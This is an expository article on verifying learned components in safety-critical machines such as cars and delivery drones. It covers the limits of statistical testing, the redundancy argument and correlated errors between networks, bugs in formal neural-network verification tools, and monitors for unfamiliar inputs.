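# Verifying machine-learning components in safety-critical physical systems: diverse checkers, shared errors and checks before irreversible actions

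## What it means to verify a learned component in a physical system

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned components find pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, pick out tumours on medical scans and steer the grippers of industrial robots. When one is wrong, a machine may hurt someone, so engineers want evidence about a component before they let a machine act on its output. Verification, in the broad sense, means gathering and judging that evidence.

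Engineers verify conventional software partly by reading the program, where they can find, for example, the line that decides when to brake. A neural network has no such line because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an algorithm adjusted during training. Nobody can find gaps in the network's competence by inspecting those numbers. Testing helps, but the failures that matter most are so rare that a practical number of trials will miss many of them.

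*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, examines learned components in cars, medical robots and the power grid. It compares an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect. The comparison is rough because the accuracy is measured per photograph, while the report gives no unit for the one in a billion. If it means failures per hour, the gap is even wider, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second gives the component 36,000 chances to err every hour. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The rest of the system has to make up the difference, with extra sensors, fault detectors and further checks on the component's output.

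### Verification and validation

Safety engineers also use "verification" in a narrower sense, to mean checking that something meets its specification. They pair it with "validation", which means checking that the specification is right for the real use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reproduces the definitions of both terms from ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI safety in road vehicles. Under these definitions, verification requires "objective evidence" that the product fulfils its specified requirements, and validation requires "objective evidence" that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use.

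Suppose a switch must shut off a boiler at 90 °C. An engineer verifies the switch by heating it and reading the temperature at which it trips. She validates it by asking whether 90 °C is the right limit for this boiler and its pipework. The two tasks are separate because the specification is written down, so anyone can dispute the limit without testing the switch.

No single sentence specifies what a pedestrian detector must recognise. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked what such a specification would be, because they worried that rules capture human categories only in part and that people also need examples. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, tried the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" leads to the dictionary's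 "human", which is no easier to find in an image, because each definition relates a word to other words and not to pixels.

Training examples supply what a learned component's written specification leaves out. Delseny and colleagues concluded that engineers must treat the data set as part of the specification. The National Academies committee went further and wrote that the specification for each learning component "is a set of training examples", and that this set will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs.

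Verification and validation become harder to separate when labelled images serve as the specification. Suppose that the people who labelled the images marked wheelchair users as "other". A network trained on those images learns not to detect wheelchair users as pedestrians, and testing doesn't reveal the error because the test labels contain the same mistake. The network therefore meets its specification. Only validation could catch the mistake, but there is no written requirement to dispute, so somebody would have to notice the mislabelling among a very large number of images. If the car later hits a wheelchair user, its makers can say either that the network failed to detect a pedestrian or that it did exactly what it was trained to do. Salay and colleagues made the related point that training cannot count as verification, because the trained model is "correct by construction" with respect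 to its training set, as far as the model and learning algorithm allow.

The labelling rules do have gaps like this one. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations that work on perception for automated driving. Participants described doubt over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, instructions that changed in the middle of a project, and supervisors who relabelled an image because they read the rule differently. One participant thought that unambiguous instructions are impossible, since "images are inherently ambiguous". The interviews suggest that whoever settles a doubtful label is setting part of the car's specification, though interviews cannot measure how many labels in a real data set are wrong or how many missed detections on the road result from them.

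*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The case starts from the requirement that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To meet the "if", the component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. To meet the "only if", it must reject false alarms on input that "does not resemble the training data", so even here a definition depends on the data set. The case also sets numerical targets, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and requires the images to show people at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h.

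The effort exposed at least one gap. The posture requirement covers only upright people, and the team said openly that it had not designed SMIRK for anyone sitting or lying on the road. A network that ignores a fallen person could pass every test against that specification, but a reader can see the restriction and object to it, which is ordinary validation. Other gaps are easier to overlook. The team took its pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, and its list has adult men and women, young boys and male road workers, but no girls or wheelchair users.

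Machine learning only partly blurs the distinction between verification and validation. Engineers can write down a component's purpose and the kinds of data it needs, then check the collected data against that description. But only the examples specify how to get from pixels to the label "pedestrian".

### What ordinary safety engineering relies on

Safety engineering normally starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate how often each could happen and how severe it would be, and add safeguards until the remaining risk falls below a level that society tolerates. They derive requirements from the hazards and record the links, so that an assessor can trace a piece of code back through the design to the harm it must prevent. They build in redundancy, meaning more parts than the function needs, so that the system keeps working if one fails. They also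 look for a safe state, a condition the system can enter and hold without causing harm, such as a train standing still with its brakes on.

Newer rules for AI keep most of this scheme. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) lists ISO/PAS 8800, the EU AI Act and several others, all of which assume identified hazards, derived requirements, defined metrics and traceable evidence. A trained network fits some of these assumptions worse than others.

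Hazard analysis carries over best to learned components, because a hazard depends on the machine and its surroundings, whatever technique the machine uses. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They would have found the same two for a hand-coded detector. But nobody can list every hazard in what the National Academies committee called open worlds, settings such as public roads where new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing even under the conditions that the designers planned for.

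Learned components weaken the traceability of requirements most. The National Academies committee judged that the established safeguards against design errors in software are generally incompatible with technologies that are "not specification driven". Salay and colleagues found this conflict in ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which assumes that engineers can specify each part fully and check each refinement against the level above. With a learned component, engineers can trace requirements from the hazard only as far as the training data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a wider "specification bottleneck", in which requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unspoken expectations. It proposes using large general-purpose models to draft candidate requirements,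 which formal consistency checks, data and human reviewers would then confirm or reject. This might well bring the scattered requirements together, but it is harder to see how it would define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

A safe state remains available, but the system may fail to detect when it should enter it. The committee's example is a car that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Such a car needs a detector for fog and rain. If that detector is also a learned component, it will make errors too, and the car may keep driving in conditions it wasn't designed for.

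### Faults that every copy repeats

The value of redundancy depends on the kind of fault. Random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a memory bit flipped by a stray particle, occur at unpredictable times because of wear or chance damage. Two units seldom fail this way at the same moment, so a spare helps a great deal. A systematic fault is a flaw in the design, software, data or specification. It appears whenever the triggering conditions occur, and every identical copy repeats it.

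The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows that a backup meant for hardware faults may not protect against a software error that both units share. The rocket carted two inertial reference systems, which measure its motion, one active and one in reserve. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a value related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the reserve unit's software, and the unit stopped working. According to extracts from the inquiry report on a Universität Bielefeld web page, the active unit, identical in hardware and software, failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the inquiry's findings, reports that the launcher veered off its path at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded.

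A trained network's misjudgements are systematic faults in this sense. If two computers run the same network on the same image and one misses a pedestrian, the other will too. A second computer is still worth having because the hardware can fail at random. An ordinary network gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, so the chance in a 3% miss rate lies mostly in which images arrive. This is easy to overlook because people describe networks by error rates, which can make it sound as if the network itself errs at random.

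A learned component can be hazardous without malfunctioning. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, distinguish hazards caused by malfunctioning equipment from hazards caused by limited performance or an incomplete specification. A network that misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning is a case of limited performance, and adding copies of the same network will not fix it.

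### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier is anything that judges whether a learned component or one of its outputs is acceptable: a proof tool, a monitor, a rule, a second model or a person. A verifier that works differently from the component may catch errors that a copy of the component would miss. SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians, has two verifiers. When its network reports a pedestrian, a second trained model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of hand-written rules then checks whether the detection is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not in midair. SMIRK brakes only if the combined confidence exceeds a threshold.

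A verifier can err by passing something unsafe (a false accept) or by blocking something safe (a false reject). Either error can be fatal in SMIRK, where a false accept lets through a command to brake for a traffic cone and a false reject suppresses braking for a real person. Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, although they noted that the driver can still brake for a pedestrian but cannot counteract ghost braking.

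A verifier's error profile describes which kinds of input it errs on and how often it errs on each. Two verifiers may each err once in a hundred times, one only in low sun and the other only on small children. A buyer who saw only their average error rates would think them interchangeable.

Rates also need a unit. A demand is one occasion on which the system must judge or act correctly, and the failure probability per demand is the chance that a component errs on a demand drawn from its real operating conditions. Bensalem and colleagues write it as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

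failure probability per demand = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x)

Here N(x) is the component's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and O(x) is the probability that input *x* turns up in operation. The bracket equals 1 if the component's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The result corresponds to a measure that safety engineers already use in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The formula assumes that every input has one right answer, which is doubtful when two people would label the same image differently. In such cases, training cannot remove all of the error.

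### A parcel that nobody can recall

The following example recurs below, and all its numbers are invented. A delivery drone hovers over a customer's yard with a parcel. A learned component examines the camera image and returns "clear" or "not clear", and the drone drops the parcel only if the answer is "clear". A wrong "clear" can injure someone, and the drone cannot take back a parcel once it has dropped it. If the answer is "not clear", the drone keeps the parcel and flies home, which wastes a trip but hurts no one.

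Suppose a person is in the drop zone in 2,000 of 100,000 deliveries, and the component wrongly outputs "clear" in 20 of those 2,000. In the other 98,000 deliveries, it wrongly outputs "not clear" 2,940 times. The formula counts all 2,960 errors alike and gives a failure probability of about 3 in 100 per demand. The probability of a dangerous failure, where the component outputs "clear" with a person present, is 2 in 10,000 per demand. A supplier who quotes a single figure should say which of these it is.

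Suppose the 20 dangerous errors consisted of missing 5 of the 1,900 people who were standing or walking and 15 of the 100 who were lying on the grass. The company then expands to a seaside town where 500 of every 2,000 people in the drop zone are lying down. The component still misses the same share of each group, but it will now make about 79 dangerous errors in 100,000 deliveries, roughly four times as many as before. The National Academies committee described this effect in medicine, where a model trained on scans from a university hospital makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

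The company will want a verifier to check each "clear" answer before the drone releases the parcel. A second copy of the same network, working from the same image, would accept all 20 of the original wrong answers. Whether other verifiers would do better depends on how they differ in the demands on which they err, how strongly their agreement indicates that the yard is clear, and when they must act, since no verdict can help once the parcel has left the drone.

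## What testing can show, and the argument from redundancy

Before paying for a verifier, the drone company could try to show by testing alone that its component is safe enough. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how rare dangerous failures must be.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the company wants to claim that the component fails dangerously with a probability below *p* per demand. It runs *n* test deliveries and sees no such failure. If the true probability were *p* or higher, the component would get through all *n* deliveries with a probability of at most (1 − p)^n. The company can make its claim with confidence 1 − α once that figure has dropped to α:

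(1 − p)^n ≤ α, which for small p means n ≥ −ln(α)/p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the company needs about 3/p deliveries without a dangerous failure. That is 3 million deliveries for a target of one in a million and 3 billion for one in a billion. At 1,000 test deliveries a day, 3 million would take about eight years and 3 billion more than 8,000 years.

These figures are minimums. If the component fails once during the test, the required number of deliveries rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Even a component ten times better than its target has about one chance in four of failing at least once in the original 3/p deliveries. The calculation also assumes that the deliveries are independent and resemble real ones, so a thousand flights over the same empty lawn provide far less evidence than a thousand realistic deliveries. If the company retrains the network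 halfway through the test, the earlier deliveries are strictly speaking evidence about a different network.

Researchers recognised the limits of testing before the present generation of learned components. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing could not establish failure probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion for flights of one to ten hours. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that engineers often cannot demonstrate that the most critical software meets its requirements, even where they might be able to meet them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars and estimated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of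 millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or centuries.

### What driverless mileage establishes

Driverless fleets have since covered distances of that order, though while carrying paying passengers rather than in testing before release. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its crash data. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports a total of 127 million miles up to September 2025, and Waymo had passed 270 million by the end of June 2026.

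Waymo's driving record provides a lot of evidence about injuries. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reported 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or a death per million miles, against 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 50. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, even with so few crashes, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around three is about nine, less than a fifth of the number expected at the human rate.

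The remaining doubts concern the comparison with human drivers. Waymo compiled these figures itself, although its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It weights the human crash rates towards the districts where its cars drive most, and it leaves out freeways. It does not correct for serious crashes that human drivers never report, which if anything makes the humans look safer than they are. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The data therefore support a claim about serious injuries on those streets, but provide little evidence about driving on a country road in snow.

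Death rates are harder to establish. Waymo's main category combines deaths with serious injuries, so its rate doesn't give a separate death rate. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse than average. A fleet with no deaths in 270 million miles would fall just short, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 470 million. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 3 billion miles without a death. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 13 further years.

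With so few events, the result also depends heavily on which deaths are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas that happened after the period covered by the published data and outside its five areas. A tally that ignores fault, as Waymo's does, would include that death, but a tally of deaths caused by the taxi's own errors might not.

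Crash rates depend on the whole car, including its maps and sensors, and on everyone else on the road. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Nobody can calculate the pedestrian-detection network's probability of failure per demand from such numbers.

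Engineers have other evidence about a car before it drives its first mile, but the zero-failure bound ignores it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list by a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. This question seems more realistic, but according to the post, strong claims are still hard to prove, and confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence engineers had before it.

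### The argument from redundancy

Redundancy seems to offer a way round the numbers. Instead of testing one system to one failure in a billion, engineers build two subsystems for the same task and argue as follows:

1. Harm occurs only if both subsystems fail on the same demand.
2. To reach a target of *p* for the pair, each subsystem therefore need only reach √p, because √p × √p = p.
3. Testers can afford to show that each subsystem reaches √p.
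4. The two subsystems fail independently, which is what permits the multiplication.

If all of this holds, the system needs far less testing. For a target of one in a billion, √p is about one in 32,000. Each subsystem has to be tested at 97.5% confidence so that both results hold together at 95%. That takes about 117,000 failure-free demands per subsystem, compared with 3 billion for a direct test.

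Whether harm requires both subsystems to fail depends on how the engineers combine their answers. The drone can require two "clear" answers before it drops the parcel, because a false "not clear" only wastes a trip. A car that brakes whenever either subsystem reports a danger will detect more pedestrians, but it will also make more unnecessary stops, which can hurt people. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway it was not qualified for and stopped in the right-hand lane. A car trying to go around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

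In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) aim for at most one accident in a billion hours caused by a sensing mistake, whether the car misses a danger or reacts to a "ghost", a danger that isn't there. Testing this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They instead propose a majority vote among three subsystems, engineered separately around different technologies: cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

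They assume only that the chance of two subsystems making the same type of mistake together is at most *c* times the product of their separate chances. A *c* of 1 covers independence, and a larger *c* allows for some overlap. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most *q*, any given pair misses it together with probability at most cq². Three subsystems make three pairs, so the majority misses a danger with probability at most 3cq². The same bound holds for ghosts, which brings the total to 6cq². They calculate that, because *q* is squared, about 100,000 examples for each subsystem can replace a billion.

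Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case for a modest *c* on how the sensors work. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras perform worse in bad weather but are unlikely to make errors because of metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there, so the two would make different types of error. This engineering argument is sensible, but they do not measure *c* or give a value for it.

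*c* can be large even when two sensors have no weakness in common. In the drone example, a person is in the drop zone in 2,000 of 100,000 deliveries, and the camera network misses 20 of them. Suppose the company adds a heat sensor that also misses 20, and that the two devices miss people independently of each other. Each misses one person in 100, so together they miss one in 10,000, or two per million deliveries. Multiplying the two failure rates per delivery, 2 in 10,000 each, gives only 4 in 100 million. The actual rate is 50 times higher because both devices can make this mistake only in the 2% of deliveries when somebody is there. A *c* of 50 is tolerable, since it multiplies the number of tests needed by only about seven. If two subsystems each failed once in 32,000 demands and always failed together, *c* would be 32,000 and the second subsystem would add nothing.

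### Do neural networks fail independently?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, examined the independence premise with actual networks. They first estimated how much data a direct test would need. Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. They counted one camera frame for every ten metres, because they considered closer frames too alike to be separate evidence, and got 25 billion frames per death. They multiplied this by 3 for 95% confidence, by 10 because the public will expect machines to be safer than people, and by 2 because perception should account for no more than half of the permitted risk.

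The result is 1.5 trillion frames in the best case. Someone must also label each frame, because perception errors are not as obvious as crashes. At five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, the labelling would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's GDP that year. Several of these factors are rough assumptions, but the best case takes the favourable end of each range, and the worst case is 23,000 trillion frames.

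Two fully independent subsystems would cut the best case to 52 million frames, and three to about 1.5 million. But this reduction is very sensitive to the assumption of independence. Gottschalk and colleagues measured dependence by the correlation between failures, which is 0 if the networks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When two subsystems each fail with a small probability *q* and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is about ρq + q². With a correlation of just 0.01 and a *q* of one in 32,000, the first term is about 300 times the second, and the best case rises back from 52 million frames to 37 billion.

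The correlations they measured were far from 0.01. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on the handwritten letters in EMNIST and on CIFAR10, which holds small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The two networks in each pair differed in training data, architecture, the method of setting the initial weights, or all three.

| Pair of networks | Correlation, EMNIST | Average accuracy, EMNIST | Correlation, CIFAR10 | Average accuracy, CIFAR10 |
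|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, architecture and initial-weight method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| All three different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the data substantially affected the correlation between the networks' errors, but changing the architecture or initial weights had little effect. For the most diverse EMNIST pair, a correlation of 0.58 means that both networks were wrong on about 6.5 images in 100, whereas independent networks with the same accuracy would both have been wrong on about 1.1. The correlation fell to about 0.25 on images where the networks were least certain but was close to 1 where they were most confident. A second network of this sort therefore helps least with confident mistakes, where it would be most useful because a system is most likely to act on them.

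Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to train the networks to make independent errors by penalizing each one for giving weight to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on EMNIST to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by nearly one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. With five networks and a strong penalty, one network kept its accuracy of 91% while another fell to 39%. Other penalties could bring the correlation to zero or below, with even less benefit. Networks can evidently share fewer mistakes by making more of their own, which doesn't make a system safer.

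Giving each network a different view worked better. 3D-MNIST contains handwritten digits as three-dimensional shapes, and each of five networks was given the shapes from a different angle. The mean correlation fell to about 0.25 without any special training. The individual networks were only 70% to 82% accurate, but at least one of the five was right 97% of the time. On EMNIST, where all five networks were given the same image, at least one was right 96% of the time, although each was about 91% accurate. This gives some support to using different sensors. However, the networks were still far from independent, and Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that even the lowest correlation they observed would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

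It is uncertain how far these results apply to cars. The data sets were small academic ones, and the networks, most of them very simple, erred on between 8% and 34% of images, which would be unacceptable in a braking system. Five angles on one digit are also a poor substitute for a camera, a radar and a lidar, which respond to different physical signals. Gottschalk and colleagues called their results preliminary and said that they do not directly apply to such sensors. The experiments do show that training networks separately on separate data is not enough to assume that their errors are independent.

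### The cost of proving independence

An engineer who believes that two subsystems fail independently still has to show it. Without further assumptions, the only way to show that they fail together on less than a fraction *p* of demands is to run both on the same demands and count the joint failures. The zero-failure bound applies to joint failures as it does to any other event, so the engineer needs about 3/*p* demands without one. Testing the whole system directly takes the same number of demands, and redundancy was supposed to avoid that much testing.

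Good results for each subsystem cannot replace this count. Suppose both subsystems handle the same 117,000 demands without a failure. This supports the claim that each fails less than once in 32,000 demands, but it is equally compatible with two subsystems that always fail together. At 95% confidence, the test directly shows only that joint failures occur less than about once in 39,000 demands, whereas the target was one in a billion.

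Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same result from the correlation. Redundancy gives its full saving only if the correlation is no larger than about √p. An estimate from *N* demands has a typical error of about 1/√N, so *N* must be of the order of 1/p for the error to be small enough. At 95% confidence, *N* must be 2.7/p for an upper limit on the correlation or 3.8/p for a two-sided interval, close to the 3/p needed for the direct test. Butler and Finelli had already argued that, for conventional software, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, at least at these very low failure rates.

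Engineers can still argue for independence on other grounds, such as the physics of two sensors. A pair can also be much safer than either member without being independent. At a correlation of 0.01, two subsystems fail together about a hundred times less often than each fails individually. But an engineer who claims that the probability of joint failure is the square of the individual probability is relying mostly on the physical argument, and a shared cause of failure that nobody thought of, or that never appeared in testing, can invalidate it.

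Disproving independence takes much less testing than confirming it. Gottschalk and colleagues could reject it for their pairs with ordinary test sets. In the drone example, if the camera network and the heat sensor miss people independently, the company should expect 0.2 joint misses in 100,000 deliveries. Five joint misses would practically rule out independence, but the company would learn little from seeing none.

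## The kinds of verifier and how each one errs

Whether two verifiers fail together depends on which demands each one fails on. A proof tool and an employee looking at photographs fail on different demands, and testers have to look for their errors in different ways.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The engineer writes a precondition, which describes the region, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the task as proving that

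h(x) > 0 for every x in C

where C is the region and h is a score calculated from the network's output, positive when the output is acceptable. For an image classifier, C is often the set of all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and h is the lead of the right class over its closest rival.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a tool can check infinitely many inputs at once. Each neuron is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

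a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = 1.5 − a − b

Suppose y must stay above 0 for every x from −1 to 1. The tool first computes bounds for the whole interval. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. This doesn't prove the property, because the lower bound is below 0. The bound is too pessimistic because the calculation treats a and b as independent, although both depend on x, and a is 1 only at x = 1 while b is 1 only at x = −1. The tool therefore splits the interval at zero. For x from −1 to 0, a is 0 and y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. For x from 0 to 1, b is 0 and y has the same range. Both ranges are above 0, so the property holds.

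Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, divide the methods in use into two groups. Incomplete methods rely on approximations like the first pass above. They work on larger networks but can raise false alarms about properties that are true. Complete methods keep splitting the problem into cases, or use a constraint solver, until they find a proof or a counterexample. They are slow because every ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases.

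The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which in principle means 2^300 cases per network, a 91-digit number. In 2017 Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a constraint solver for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They run an annual contest in which every tool faces the same problems on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

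In the contest's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But many of the networks are small or simplified. The object detector in the contest takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. Training a network to be easier to verify also lowers its accuracy. One classifier of small colour photographs got 83.5% of them right, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay right if every pixel shifted by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar classifier, trained to withstand shifts of 8/255, got 57.2% right, and 35.5% could be proved to stay right under those larger shifts. A drone company could hardly use the second classifier, because it is wrong on more than four photographs in ten.

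### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the region of inputs it was made for. In the small network above, the proof for x between −1 and 1 stays valid even if x can reach 2, where y falls to −0.5. The drone company might prove that its network keeps answering "not clear" for every slight change of brightness around 500 photographs of occupied yards, but a photograph of a person lying in a new position would fall outside all 500 regions. Bensalem and colleagues note that the tools for checking such regions can handle only a limited number of neurons or changing inputs, so engineers cannot enlarge the regions until they cover every yard. Dolcetti and colleagues add that most proofs concern a model and not the system around it. A proof about the network does not cover a smeared lens or an error in the code that resizes the image.

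Running the proof during operation can keep the region small. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that does this for a learned safety certificate, a function that marks the states from which a controller can stay out of danger. Checking the certificate over every possible state gets exponentially harder as the number of variables grows. With six variables, a grid of 100 points per variable has a trillion points. But a machine can reach only a few of those states in the next few seconds, so the monitor calculates a region that must contain them and checks the certificate there.

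If the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the machine takes 2 seconds to reach a safe state, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish in under 0.1 seconds. The guarantee no longer holds if the check finishes late or the machine leaves the predicted region. Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a satellite rendezvous task, where it added little computing time.

### False proofs

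A tool is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, but bugs can make a proof tool unsound. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, even though the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. The worst tool gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one. Five tools gave none, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, so they are not false-accept rates.

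Some tools also report "proved" without a proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes and accepts the property if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

The contest's organisers have no answer key for most problems. When tools disagree, the organisers run the claimed counterexample through the network, which exposes a false proof only if some tool has found a counterexample. In 2023 the tool Marabou reported proofs for an entire set of problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network. No competitor could refute the proofs, but they later turned out to be unsound, as Zhou and colleagues recount. In 2026 the tool ACT, which placed tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer set, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may well be right, but the contest could hardly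 have caught an error because the set's designers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to provide test cases with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while staying correct on the surrounding inputs, then kept as counterexamples the 206 points that strong automated searches failed to find. Any tool that claims to prove a network correct throughout a region containing one of these counterexamples has a bug.

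Three established tools reported proofs of properties that planted counterexamples violated. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its two search modes, did this for all ten counterexamples planted in two of the networks. The 2023 version of Marabou did it for 29 of 30 in three other networks. The 2024 version of Marabou and a fourth tool, PyRAT, reported no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

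Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a library that both tools use to handle average pooling, in which a network slides a window over an image and averages the pixels inside. The library treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, so it returned wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

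The bug produced false proofs only for one type of layer with one type of setting, so a tool's failure rate depends on how often its users' networks have that layer with that setting. These results therefore don't give a general failure rate such as "10 in 206". A clean result on SoundnessBench is limited evidence of soundness, because the tools left most of the planted cases undecided. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to write out their proofs, which a separate program could then check.

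False rejects, which here are true properties that a tool fails to prove in time, are easier to count. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, so it failed on 61% of them. The best tools proved all 139.

Rounding adds a small uncertainty in both directions. Many tools model the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step. An input very close to the boundary can therefore change sides depending on the software that runs the network.

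### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A learned component is more likely to err on inputs unlike its training data, so engineers often add a monitor that looks for such inputs while the system runs. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) call this a situation monitor and distinguish it from a function monitor, which looks for critical errors in what the component does.

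A typical situation monitor converts each training image into a short list of numbers and stores the lists. In operation, it converts each new image the same way and measures how far its list is from the stored ones. Other monitors use a network trained to compress and rebuild images, and treat a badly rebuilt image as unfamiliar. In both designs, engineers choose a threshold beyond which the monitor blocks the component's answer.

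A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still be poor at detecting wrong outputs. In one VNN-COMP entry, a network trained on German traffic signs correctly classified 96.5% of German signs, 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs from the same classes. A monitor that flagged every Chinese sign and no German ones would block more than four correct answers for every error it caught, and it would miss every error on a German sign.

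The drone could have the same problem. Suppose a supplier offers a monitor that catches 95% of snow-covered yards, which are absent from the training data. If only 2 of the component's 20 wrong "clear" answers happen in snow, the monitor can prevent at most those 2. It may miss a person lying on an ordinary lawn, because the person may take up only a small part of an image that closely resembles the training data.

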